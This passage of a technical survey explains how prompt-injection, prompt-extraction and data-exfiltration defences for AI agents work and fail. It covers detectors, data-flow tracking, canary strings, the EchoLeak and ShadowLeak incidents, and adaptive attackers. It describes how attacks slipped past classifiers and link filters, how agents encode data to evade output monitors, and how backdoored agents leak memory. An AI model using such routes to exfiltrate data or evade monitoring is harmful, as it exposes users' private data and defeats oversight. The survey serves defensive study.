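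In streams that mixed harmless queries with four kinds of attack, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, though a 3.4% false-positive rate is high for a chat service. On LeakAgent, which trains a model to generate extraction attempts, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 35%, the open scanner LLM Guard about 71%, and AdvGuard at least 94%. The comparison favours AdvGuard because its classifier was trained on extraction attempts, while Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions.

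The cluster analysis starts only when a cluster has 30 messages, so only the single-message classifier can catch shorter attacks. AdvGuard cannot link attempts from different accounts. It also doesn't check the model's replies, so it cannot detect whether the system prompt has leaked. Other software can compare each reply with the system prompt and block replies that repeat long passages, but it would miss a translation or paraphrase.

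LeakGauge, described in *The Model's Tell* (2026), appends a sentence in which the model says it will reveal its system prompt, then measures the probability the model assigns to those words. A request that pushes the model towards disclosure should raise this probability before the reply begins. The operator needs access to these probabilities, but not to the model's activations.

### Tool calls that do not fit the task

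If an employee asks an AI agent only for her arrival time in Lisbon, a tool call that opens the payroll folder is suspicious. A detector can compare each tool call with her request, as Meta's separate check on agent actions does. A simpler method, Tool Filter, has the model list the tools the task requires before reading any outside text, then removes the rest.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested Tool Filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The filter works well when an attack needs a tool that the task does not, but it cannot stop an attack that misuses a tool the task needs, such as email.

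A call's arguments therefore need checking too. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied backdoored agents that put stored conversation data into ordinary-looking web requests. Three defences failed to prevent this because they inspected incoming text rather than the outgoing requests that contained the data. The paper proposes flagging long, unreadable arguments and any argument derived from the agent's memory. It also proposes requiring explicit permission for an agent to read private memory and contact the network in the same run.

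### Patterns and checksums

Many credentials have a fixed form, such as a known prefix followed by a set number of characters, so a regular expression can find them in a tool call or reply. Payment card numbers also contain a check digit. To test a card number, software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For example, 5371 passes because its digits, from the right, give 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10. Only one in ten random numbers passes, so the test rules out most order numbers that look like card numbers.

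Microsoft's open-source Presidio combines patterns with a language model that recognises names. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), Presidio's pattern matches score 0.85 or 1.0 depending on checksum validation. These scores are weights chosen by the developers, so 0.85 does not mean an 85% probability.

In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested three credential scanners on ten types of key. Mishra's own scanner found all ten, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how realistic the test keys were, and TruffleHog found six. Ten types are too few to rank the tools, and TruffleHog did better when related credentials appeared together, as they often do in real files. On about 290,000 lines of real code, the scanners reported between 0.03 and 0.23 findings per 1,000 lines, but most of the findings from Gitleaks and TruffleHog came from Mishra's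 own project, which is full of imitation keys.

Small details in a detection pattern can make a scanner miss sensitive data entirely. Gitleaks failed to detect six of the nine key types it normally recognises when certain punctuation followed the key, as it often does in code and web addresses. The project's tests had not revealed this because they always placed keys in the same kind of position. Operators can find such gaps by planting imitation keys in the formats their agents produce.

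Strict search patterns miss credentials, and loose ones raise too many false alarms. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports a test of scanners on live web applications. One scanner, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms. Another, Titus, found only 20.6% of the credentials, though 78.4% of its alarms were real. A language model can help by reviewing the matches from a loose pattern. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned for this task reached an F1 of 0.985 on 3,000 candidates. Half of those candidates were real secrets, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic.

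### Trained recognisers for personal data

Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, so developers train models to recognise them from context. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) describes a free model that labels every token in a text. It has eight categories, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets. A token can begin an item, continue it, end it or form the whole item, which gives 32 labels, plus one for ordinary text. In "Ben Morgan lives", "Ben" begins a name, "Morgan" ends it and "lives" is ordinary text. The software then chooses the highest-scoring consistent sequence of labels, so a name cannot end before it begins.

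| Test of Privacy Filter | Share of flagged text that was sensitive | Share of sensitive text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Credentials in code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on 10% of that dataset's training texts | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Short examples that name the type of data first | 95.1% | 86.3% |
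| The same kind of data with no context | 81.6% | 58.4% |
| Digits written as words | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Unusual spacing | 69.9% | 63.1% |

The 41.4% partly reflects the dataset's labels, which count only information about the person asking the question as sensitive. The loss of context matters more for exfiltration, because an outgoing tool call may contain nothing but a phone number. Privacy Filter caught 91.9% of numbers introduced as phone numbers but only 31.8% of those given alone.

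Results for Presidio vary even more between tests. In *REDACT* (2026), it found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found only 2% of partially disclosed items. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, whereas the card rule in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reached an F1 of 95.5% on that project's own benchmark. This may be because invented card numbers fail the checksum, in which case a detector that rejects them is working correctly.

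Good benchmark results can also hide false alarms on ordinary traffic. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore compares detectors at thresholds that flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. False alarms do less damage if the system alters the text instead of blocking it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company whose software can replace sensitive values with realistic substitutes before a prompt reaches an outside model, then restore the originals in the response. The company uses this to reduce exposure and does not promise to catch every value.

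Even a perfect recogniser would not establish who is entitled to the data. The hotel in Lisbon, for example, needs the guest's name.

### Canary strings and encoded data

A canary string, or honeytoken, is a fake piece of data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea, which includes fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. An operator might put a fake password in a payroll folder and search every reply and tool call for it. If the password is a random string of 20 lower-case letters and digits, there are about 10³¹ possible values, so an exact match is almost never a coincidence. A match can still be innocent, for instance if an employee asks the assistant to copy the whole folder.

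Canaries miss any theft that doesn't include them, such as when an attacker takes one real salary from the folder but not the fake password. Some canary files instead send an alert when someone opens them, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails when software strips out active content, which typically happens before a language model reads a file.

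An attacker can also extract a credential in pieces over several turns. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) therefore combines exact matching of fake credentials with a running estimate of how much the agent has leaked. The system does not cover credentials passed in structured tool-call arguments, which is an important gap for agents.

Encoding the data defeats most of these checks. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that disguise sensitive data before sending it out. On 126 exfiltration scenarios, a detector that read only the output had an AUROC of 0.518, close to chance. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.918, apparently because the activations show that the model is encoding something. Software can decode common formats before it searches for secrets, but only the formats its developers anticipated. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel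 Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that even the spacing of innocent-looking text can carry a key.

### Tracking who may read each value

Data-flow tracking does not try to recognise sensitive text. It records where each value came from and applies a fixed rule before the value leaves. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, each value can carry the set of people allowed to read it, written R(x) below. When the agent combines two values, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

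R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

The system allows a send only if every recipient is in that set.

Suppose Ana asks her email assistant to summarise two emails, one about a budget and one about a schedule. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the budget email, and Ana, Carla and Dev may read the schedule email. Only Ana and Carla may read both, so only they may read the summary. The assistant can send it to Carla, but the rule blocks sending it to Dev, even if Carla is also a recipient. Translating or encoding the summary doesn't change this, because the software calculates the label from the inputs. The rule would block Dev even if the summary contained nothing from the budget email, since the software cannot reliably determine which inputs affected the model's output.

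FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and once the main model has read it, FIDES can block consequential actions such as a payment. To avoid blocking all such actions after the first untrusted email, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables. The main model can have the email tool forward a variable without reading its contents. If it needs information from the text, it can query a separate, quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES can also restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

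The readers rule, if applied strictly, would stop the assistant from sending an arrival time to the hotel, because the hotel is not one of the calendar event's readers. A policy can make an exception when the decision to send depends only on trusted text, such as the employee's own request, because the disclosure is then presumably intentional.

FIDES allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo when its rules were enforced, but this result depends on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. AgentDojo's scoring reported three successful attacks, which they reviewed and excluded. Across the systems, one of their reasons for excluding a case was that the attack only altered text and didn't change the agent's actions. Such an attack could still mislead a user.

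The table shows the share of attack-free tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent, but both had the rules switched on. Average completion across the four settings fell from about 84% with the unprotected agent to 50%. Some of this loss was deliberate. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behaviour an injection relies on. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better, and newer models may reduce the loss further.

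Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two roles more strictly. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes it, one model plans the task without seeing any tool outputs, and a quarantined model reads the outputs but makes no decisions. The planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and the software checks each tool call based on where its data came from. This makes the system less flexible, because a planner that never reads an email cannot work out new steps from what the email says. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo suggests how much this matters, with the right sequence of actions depending on the data in 5% of office tasks but about 44% of banking tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance that a plan is safe.

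A detector estimates whether a text is an attack, so an attacker can reword the text until the estimate is wrong. Rewording does not change the result of a data-flow rule, but the rule can still fail if data is labeled incorrectly or a route out of the system is not covered. FIDES also does not prevent indirect leaks. If an agent opens one web page when a contract is signed and another when it is not, anyone who can see which page it opened learns whether the contract is signed, even though no contract text left the system.

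### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. An outsider could exploit the flaw, later named EchoLeak, by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the reply could send confidential information to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything. That information could include any internal message or file that Copilot could retrieve for the employee.

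*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that failed. Microsoft's injection classifier passed the attacker's email because it was worded like a normal business request to a person. A filter meant to remove outside links from replies did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser's list of approved sites included a Microsoft service through which data could get out.

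Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on June 11, and customers did not have to do anything. It reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping some links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. They worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their assessment of which other defences would have stopped it is theoretical.

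*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that also let attackers hide inbox data in a link, although the user had to click the link for the attack to work.

A readers rule could have blocked EchoLeak, since the outsider wasn't allowed to read the internal files, but only if the system treated displaying a reply as a possible way to send data. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, so its standard rules would have needed to be extended to cover those replies.

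A company's own network monitoring may not help either. ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, sent data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never have appeared in the customer's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Checks on outgoing links

Opening a web address sends that address to the site's owner, along with any data written into it. Software often does this automatically to load an image or preview. Willison (2023) reported that OpenAI had started checking image links before ChatGPT displayed them. Willison (2024) described how data can leak the same way in Slack and Discord, which fetch links to show previews, and noted that apps posting to Slack can switch previews off.

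*Silent Egress* (2026) tested several defences on an agent that, when unprotected, leaked data through web requests in every run. Telling the model not to follow instructions from web pages reduced leaks to 67% of runs. A filter for words such as "password" triggered in only 23% of runs, probably because the agent sometimes reformatted the data. Allowing requests only to a list of approved sites blocked every attempt.

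The paper also tested a filter based on entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. Random keys tend to score higher than ordinary words. The filter blocked values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits. But a string of 16 different characters has exactly 4 bits, so no value that short can trigger it. The agent made no leak attempts while this filter was active, so the experiment does not show how many the filter would catch.

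Approved-site lists are less reliable in practice than in that test. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved site, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and users can get into the habit of clicking through these.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. The agent can open an indexed address automatically. For any other address, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that similar protection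 covers navigation in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research.

This check works even if the agent encodes the data, because a newly made address will not be in the index whatever it contains. It also blocks harmless new addresses, such as a private link to a hotel booking, and OpenAI does not report how often this happens. In Embrace The Red's review, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent security researcher argues that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of which public pages to open. The researcher suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, and warns that the protection works only in products whose developers remember to use it.

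## Combining detectors and acting on alarms

EchoLeak got past three protections in a row, so a system with several detectors can still miss an attack. A second detector adds protection only by catching attacks the first one misses.

### Two detectors on the same text

Suppose detector A catches 80% of attacks, detector B catches 60%, and each flags 1% of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of attacks get past both. Raising an alarm when either detector fires therefore catches 92% of attacks and flags 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of harmless texts. Requiring both to fire catches only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of attacks but flags 0.01% of harmless texts.

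In the earlier example of a million tool outputs with 100 injections, the "either" rule gives 92 real alarms and about 19,900 false ones. The "both" rule gives 48 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator might check outputs more closely when either detector flags them and block them automatically when both do.

Real detectors often miss the same attacks, since many were trained on the same public attack collections. If A catches 80 of 100 attacks and B catches only 10% of the 20 that A misses, B adds 2 and the joint TPR is 82%. B can still have a TPR of 60% if it also catches 58 of the attacks that A catches. An operator considering B should therefore test it on the attacks A misses, since B's overall TPR is a poor measure of what it would add.

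False alarms can also overlap. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains that the FPR of the "either" rule lies between the higher of the individual rates and their sum, in this case between 1% and 2%. Overlap lowers that FPR but raises the FPR of the "both" rule, which could reach 1% if the two detectors flag the same harmless texts.

A fair comparison also keeps the joint FPR fixed. To guarantee that two detectors together flag at most 1% of harmless texts, an operator could set each to flag 0.5%, but each would then catch fewer attacks. The same paper used classifiers to detect changes in the traffic that a safety classifier receives. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third did not increase the number. The thresholds did not change when classifiers were added, so some of that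 small gain may come from allowing more false alarms.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. Combining detectors caught more attacks and flagged slightly more harmless samples, but some attacks got past the text detectors and the image detectors alike. The detectors largely failed on attacks that contain no explicit instruction, which make up 390 of the benchmark's 991 malicious texts. Combining models helped even less with a different task, recognising false statements by language models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports that none of three ensembles beat the best single model, apparently because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

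### What a cascade saves and what it loses

If the first detector in a cascade uses 1 unit of compute per text and passes 5% of texts to a second detector that uses 50 units, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per text. Running the second detector on every text would use about fourteen times as much compute.

The cascade saves computation, but the expensive detector never receives the attacks that the cheap one misses. If the cheap detector catches 80% of attacks and the expensive one catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 76%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 80%. To catch more attacks, the operator can lower the cheap detector's threshold. If it then sends 20% of texts to the expensive one, including 96% of attacks, the average computation rises to 11 units and the cascade catches about 91%. The extra false alarms at the cheap stage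 only add computation, as in Anthropic's cascade.

Average delay can also be misleading. If every text gets a 0.04-second check and one in twenty then gets a 1.5-second check, the average delay is about 0.12 seconds, but the texts that get both checks take more than 1.5 seconds. Running both checks at once on every text avoids adding the two delays together, but it gives up the computation saved by running the slower check on only some texts.

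A fixed cascade also depends on the first detector being right when it is confident. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a system that chooses detectors separately for each input. SCOUT finds the ten most similar inputs in a set of 400 examples on which every detector has already run. A small language model uses the detectors' results on those ten to predict which detectors will be right on the new input. The chosen detectors vote, and if they disagree too much, SCOUT can ask GPT-4o to decide.

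The researchers tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 s |
| DeBERTa classifier | 23.1% | 32.8% | 9 s |
| PIGuard | 9.8% | 63.6% | 203 s |
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

SCOUT missed 16 attacks, compared with 30 for GPT-4o alone, and took 40% less time. However, false alarms more than tripled, from 4 to 14, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 5.1-point drop in the share of harmless inputs that pass. The gain in detection comes from differences between the detectors. For example, the DeBERTa classifier missed none of the attacks in the benchmark's tool category, while GPT-4o missed 21% of them. The team built its own benchmark and deliberately included many hard cases, so the rates would differ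 on ordinary traffic.

### Singapore's judge for public chatbots

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, needed a detector fast enough to check messages to public-service chatbots while people wait. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, compared small classifiers, specialised guard models and general models prompted as judges. They tested them on 159 attacks that GPT-4o had written and refined against the chatbots, and on 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, including forceful but legitimate instructions chosen because they resemble attacks.

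The judge's prompt requires the model to strip away any fictional or academic framing, classify what the user wants, look for signs of a protective purpose and assess the possible harm, in that order. The model then drafts a verdict, criticises the draft, and gives a final verdict with low, medium or high confidence. The software converts this to a score between 0 and 1, so operators can adjust the threshold.

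In the table, the share of harmless prompts flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Seconds per prompt | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.04 | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.53 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 2.02 | 91.8% | 4.8% |
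| GPT-5 mini | 2.67 | 83.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.04 | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 | 89.3% | 3.6% |

GovTech deployed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had an F1 of 0.844. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1, 0.871, but took more than twice as long. Letting the models reason at length before answering made them slower and did not improve any model's F1.

F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are attacks, which was 17% in this test. If one prompt in ten thousand were an attack, about 0.2% of Flash-Lite's alarms would be real, compared with about 2% of GPT-5.1's. Both figures are rough because GPT-5.1 raised only three false alarms and the harmless prompts were harder to classify than usual. Prompt Guard's poor result is unsurprising because it defines attacks narrowly.

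The published results for Amazon's commercial guardrail look wrong. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 59 of the 159 attacks and flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts. If its verdicts were accidentally reversed, it actually caught 100 of the attacks and flagged 3 of the harmless prompts, which is much more plausible. The paper's claim to have outperformed Amazon's product therefore needs checking.

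Le and colleagues also combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. They chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this process for a total of five runs. GPT-5.1 alone had an F1 of 0.880 in this test. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. But only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, and every group of four did worse than the best three models within it.

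Even the best gain is small. Catching one more of the 159 attacks raises F1 by about 0.004, so going from one model to three improved F1 by as much as catching five or six more attacks would. Using all three would also make every user wait for Claude Haiku 4.5, the slowest of them. Le and colleagues suggest using the pair of GPT models to label data offline, where no user has to wait.

### The alerts in Microsoft Defender for Cloud

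Microsoft Defender for Cloud monitors software that companies run on cloud services and sends alerts to their security teams. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes each AI alert and its severity but gives no error rates. In the table, the first four alerts depend on the content of a prompt or reply, and the last three depend on a change from an application's usual behaviour.

| Alert | Likely target | What triggers it | What it does not prove |
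|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt | Jailbreak | A verdict from Prompt Shields | That the model complied, or that the user meant harm |
| ASCII smuggling | Prompt injection | Invisible characters that may carry instructions | That the user knew about them, or that the model obeyed |
| Phishing link in a reply | Poisoning | A known malicious address | Whether the application, the model or its data supplied the link |
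| Credentials in a reply | Exfiltration | Text recognised as a credential | That the credential works, or that the recipient had no right to it |
| Anomalous tool invocation | Injection or exfiltration | A tool call unlike those expected | That an attacker caused it |
| Sensitive-data anomaly (retired) | Exfiltration | Types of sensitive data new to the application's replies | That the data reached the wrong person |
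| Access anomaly | Any, through a stolen account or key | New addresses, programs or sign-in methods | That the requests were illegitimate |

Other alerts cover connections from suspicious addresses and floods of requests meant to run up a company's bill. In March 2026, Microsoft added a preview alert for malicious content in uploaded models. Microsoft states that the service scans only text, which leaves a large gap because it would not examine an instruction inside an image.

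According to Microsoft, Defender takes its jailbreak verdicts from Prompt Shields and passes them to the security team. A jailbreak alert therefore repeats the Prompt Shields verdict and misses the same attacks. An alert for an anomalous tool call is separate evidence, so an analyst should look first at conversations that trigger both. In the example with independent detectors, requiring two alarms raised the share of real alarms from 0.8% to about 32%.

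The jailbreak alert comes in two versions, both of medium severity. "Blocked" means that Prompt Shields stopped the prompt. "Detected" means that it recognised a possible attack but let the prompt through, either because of the customer's filter settings or because its confidence was low. If the settings let through a prompt that was flagged with confidence, the analyst should check at once what the model replied, whereas a low-confidence detection is more likely to be a false alarm. A blocked prompt can matter too, since the same user may already be trying another wording.

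An operator also has to check that blocking rules still block after a vendor changes its products. On July 1, 2026, Microsoft moved security for agents built with its Foundry and Copilot Studio tools to Agent 365, a separately licensed product, while alerts for the underlying models stayed in Defender for Cloud. Miller (2026), in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*, notes that the move increases costs. Existing blocking rules in Agent 365 stopped blocking that day, and customers had to define them again. Events under those rules also became searchable records instead of alerts, so a team that only watched for alerts might not have noticed.

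Anomaly alerts need a period of normal use to learn from. Microsoft says its sensitive-data alert will not fire for new resources "for a certain period of time", but does not say how long. A leak during that period would raise no alarm and could become part of what the detector treats as normal. After it, a harmless new feature, such as answering payroll questions, could trigger a false alarm. Microsoft introduced this alert as a preview in April 2025 and retired it thirteen months later.

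Microsoft's accounts differ on how much an alert proves. Its alert list says that a request from a suspicious program means the customer's resources were "likely compromised", but *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, a company blog post by anas_hadidi (2025), says that this alert does not necessarily mean a breach. The post adds that an innocent user can trigger the ASCII smuggling alert by pasting text with hidden characters.

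Independent evidence covers only part of the product. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on conversations drawn from real failures of AI applications. It tested Prompt Shields together with Microsoft's content filter, so its result doesn't show how well Prompt Shields works alone. It checked only the AI's messages in the harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user's prompt sets off a jailbreak alert. It did not test the anomaly alerts.

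### Evidence for the analyst

An analyst who receives the phishing-link alert needs to know who asked the question, what the assistant retrieved, which tools it called and whether anyone opened the link. She also needs the full context to replay the request and trace the link to its source. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a setting that adds suspicious segments of prompts and replies to each alert. According to a walk-through on the security blog jeffreyappel.nl, the alert shows only the flagged segment, not the full prompt history. One segment may be enough to recognise a crude jailbreak, but it won't show how a conversation escalated over twenty turns or which page supplied a bad link.

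Customers can store whole prompts and replies in Purview, another Microsoft product with its own licence. Purview's data-security policies work only if the application passes along the user's identity. Without the user's identity, an analyst may have the text of an attack but no way to tell whose account sent it.

Human review usually costs far more than scanning. At Microsoft's August 2025 list price of $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens, scanning a million tool outputs of 500 tokens each would cost $400. Reviewing the alarms from a million outputs took about 840 hours in the earlier example.

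Stored prompts make that review faster and more reliable, but they also record what people asked, such as questions about an illness or a complaint about a manager. Microsoft keeps prompts and replies for 30 days under its AI protection plan to recognise patterns and anomalies. Purview makes stored text available for insider-risk investigations, checks on staff communications and legal searches, so text collected for security can end up serving other purposes. The log is also a tempting target for attackers because it gathers in one place the data that exfiltration detectors are supposed to protect. A company can reduce these risks by keeping only flagged conversations and recording who opens them, but it then has no record of the attacks its detectors missed.

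Some companies let no one read prompts, so the operator can count alarms but cannot tell how many are correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), from Microsoft, tests whether another model can estimate if each verdict is right. The three open guard models tested missed 46–59% of attacks and flagged 6–10% of harmless texts across 13 datasets. Assuming that every verdict was correct would have been right 58–69% of the time, while GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples from other datasets, judged the verdicts correctly 76–84% of the time.

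GPT-5.4 has to read the prompt to do this, so it is in effect a second, stronger detector. An operator able to run it on every prompt could use it to catch attacks directly. For companies that forbid even machines to read stored prompts, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text with a noisy string of bits derived from its embedding. A small classifier working from these strings did between 0.5 points worse and 3.1 points better than assuming every verdict was correct.

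## How attackers adapt and how detectors are tested against them

Most of the detection rates given so far come from static attacks, which the testers fixed in advance. But an attacker whose email gets blocked can reword it and try again. Adaptive tests imitate this by revising the attack in response to the defence.

### Why a static score is an upper bound

Suppose there are 100 ways to word an injection and a detector flags 95 of them. A test that picks wordings at random will measure a detection rate of about 95%. But an attacker who finds one of the other five can use it every time, and the detector will catch none of those attacks. Attackers who can revise their attacks can still use all the original wordings, so they can do at least as well as attackers who can't. A score from a fixed set of attacks is therefore at best an upper bound on how often the detector would catch attackers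 who revise.

Rewording an attack can also make it fail, because text bland enough to pass the detector may no longer control the model. A fair adaptive test therefore counts an attempt as successful only if it gets past the detector and achieves the attacker's goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks overcame twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

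### What the attacker can observe

The result of an adaptive test depends on what the simulated attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model, which apply equally well to a detector:

| The attacker observes | Realistic example | What it means if the detector holds | What it means if the detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | A detector that anyone can download, such as PIGuard | Attackers who know less should also fail, if the test attack was strong | Attackers without the weights might still fail |
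| A score for each attempt | A service that returns a confidence value | Attackers with the weights might still succeed | Hiding the scores might help |
| Only the final reply or verdict | A chat service | Attackers who learn more might still succeed | Anyone with an account and enough time might succeed |

An attacker who plants an injection on a web page often gets no reply from the assistant that reads it. But they can usually open their own account with the same assistant and test the injection there, which gives them the access described in the last row.

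An attacker's effort matters as much as their access, so PIShield's short adaptive test was weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence should not count as secure if it fails after a day of computation on a cluster of processors. This standard suits a claim that nobody can beat a detector, but it doesn't measure how much work the detector adds for an attacker.

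### DataSentinel's simulated attacker

Some detectors depend on a secret that even an attacker with the weights doesn't know. In known-answer detection, the detector instructs a separate model to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an injection, the model may follow it and fail to repeat the key, so the detector flags the text if the key is missing. This is unreliable with ordinary models, which sometimes repeat the key despite an injection and sometimes omit it when the text is harmless.

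Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, fine-tuned the detection model to be easier to hijack, which makes it more sensitive to injections. They set up the training as a game between the detector and a simulated attacker:

min over g of { average of max over x_c of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d, x_c)) − α · ℓ(y_e, f(s_t, x_c)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(s_d, x_t)) }

Here g is the detection model, s_d is its instruction and k is the key. The detector protects the model f, whose proper instruction is s_t, and the attacker wants f to output y_e. The clean text is x_t and the attacked text is x_c. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the given output, and α and β are weights, both set to 1.

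The attacker chooses x_c to maximise the expression in square brackets, which means getting the detection model g to repeat the key, so that the text seems clean, while also getting f to produce y_e. Training then adjusts g to minimise the whole expression, so that g repeats the key only when the text contains no attack. For example, if g repeats the key with a probability of 0.9 on an attacked text, the text usually seems clean and ℓ is about 0.1. Training that cuts the probability to 0.01 raises ℓ to about 4.6.

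Solving this exactly is impractical, so the software alternates between the attack and the detector for three rounds. Each round first revises a short string that joins the clean text to the injected task, then updates the detection model for 500 steps. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, roughly a tenth of the time the protected model needed for its own task.

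Liu and colleagues tested the detector on nine existing attacks and seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. It missed at most 7% of attempts using any one attack and wrongly flagged about one of 700 clean texts. Known-answer detection without the training missed up to 21% of attacks and flagged up to 10% of the clean texts for some tasks. The clean texts were mostly short, such as single sentences and text messages, so the low false-positive rate may not hold for an agent's tool outputs.

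The developers also ran three adaptive attacks, including one by an attacker who knew everything except the key. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks for six of the seven tasks. The exception was sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where the detector missed 87% when the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker only has to make the model answer its original question wrongly, which doesn't require an instruction. A hotel page that misleads an agent about the price poses the same problem.

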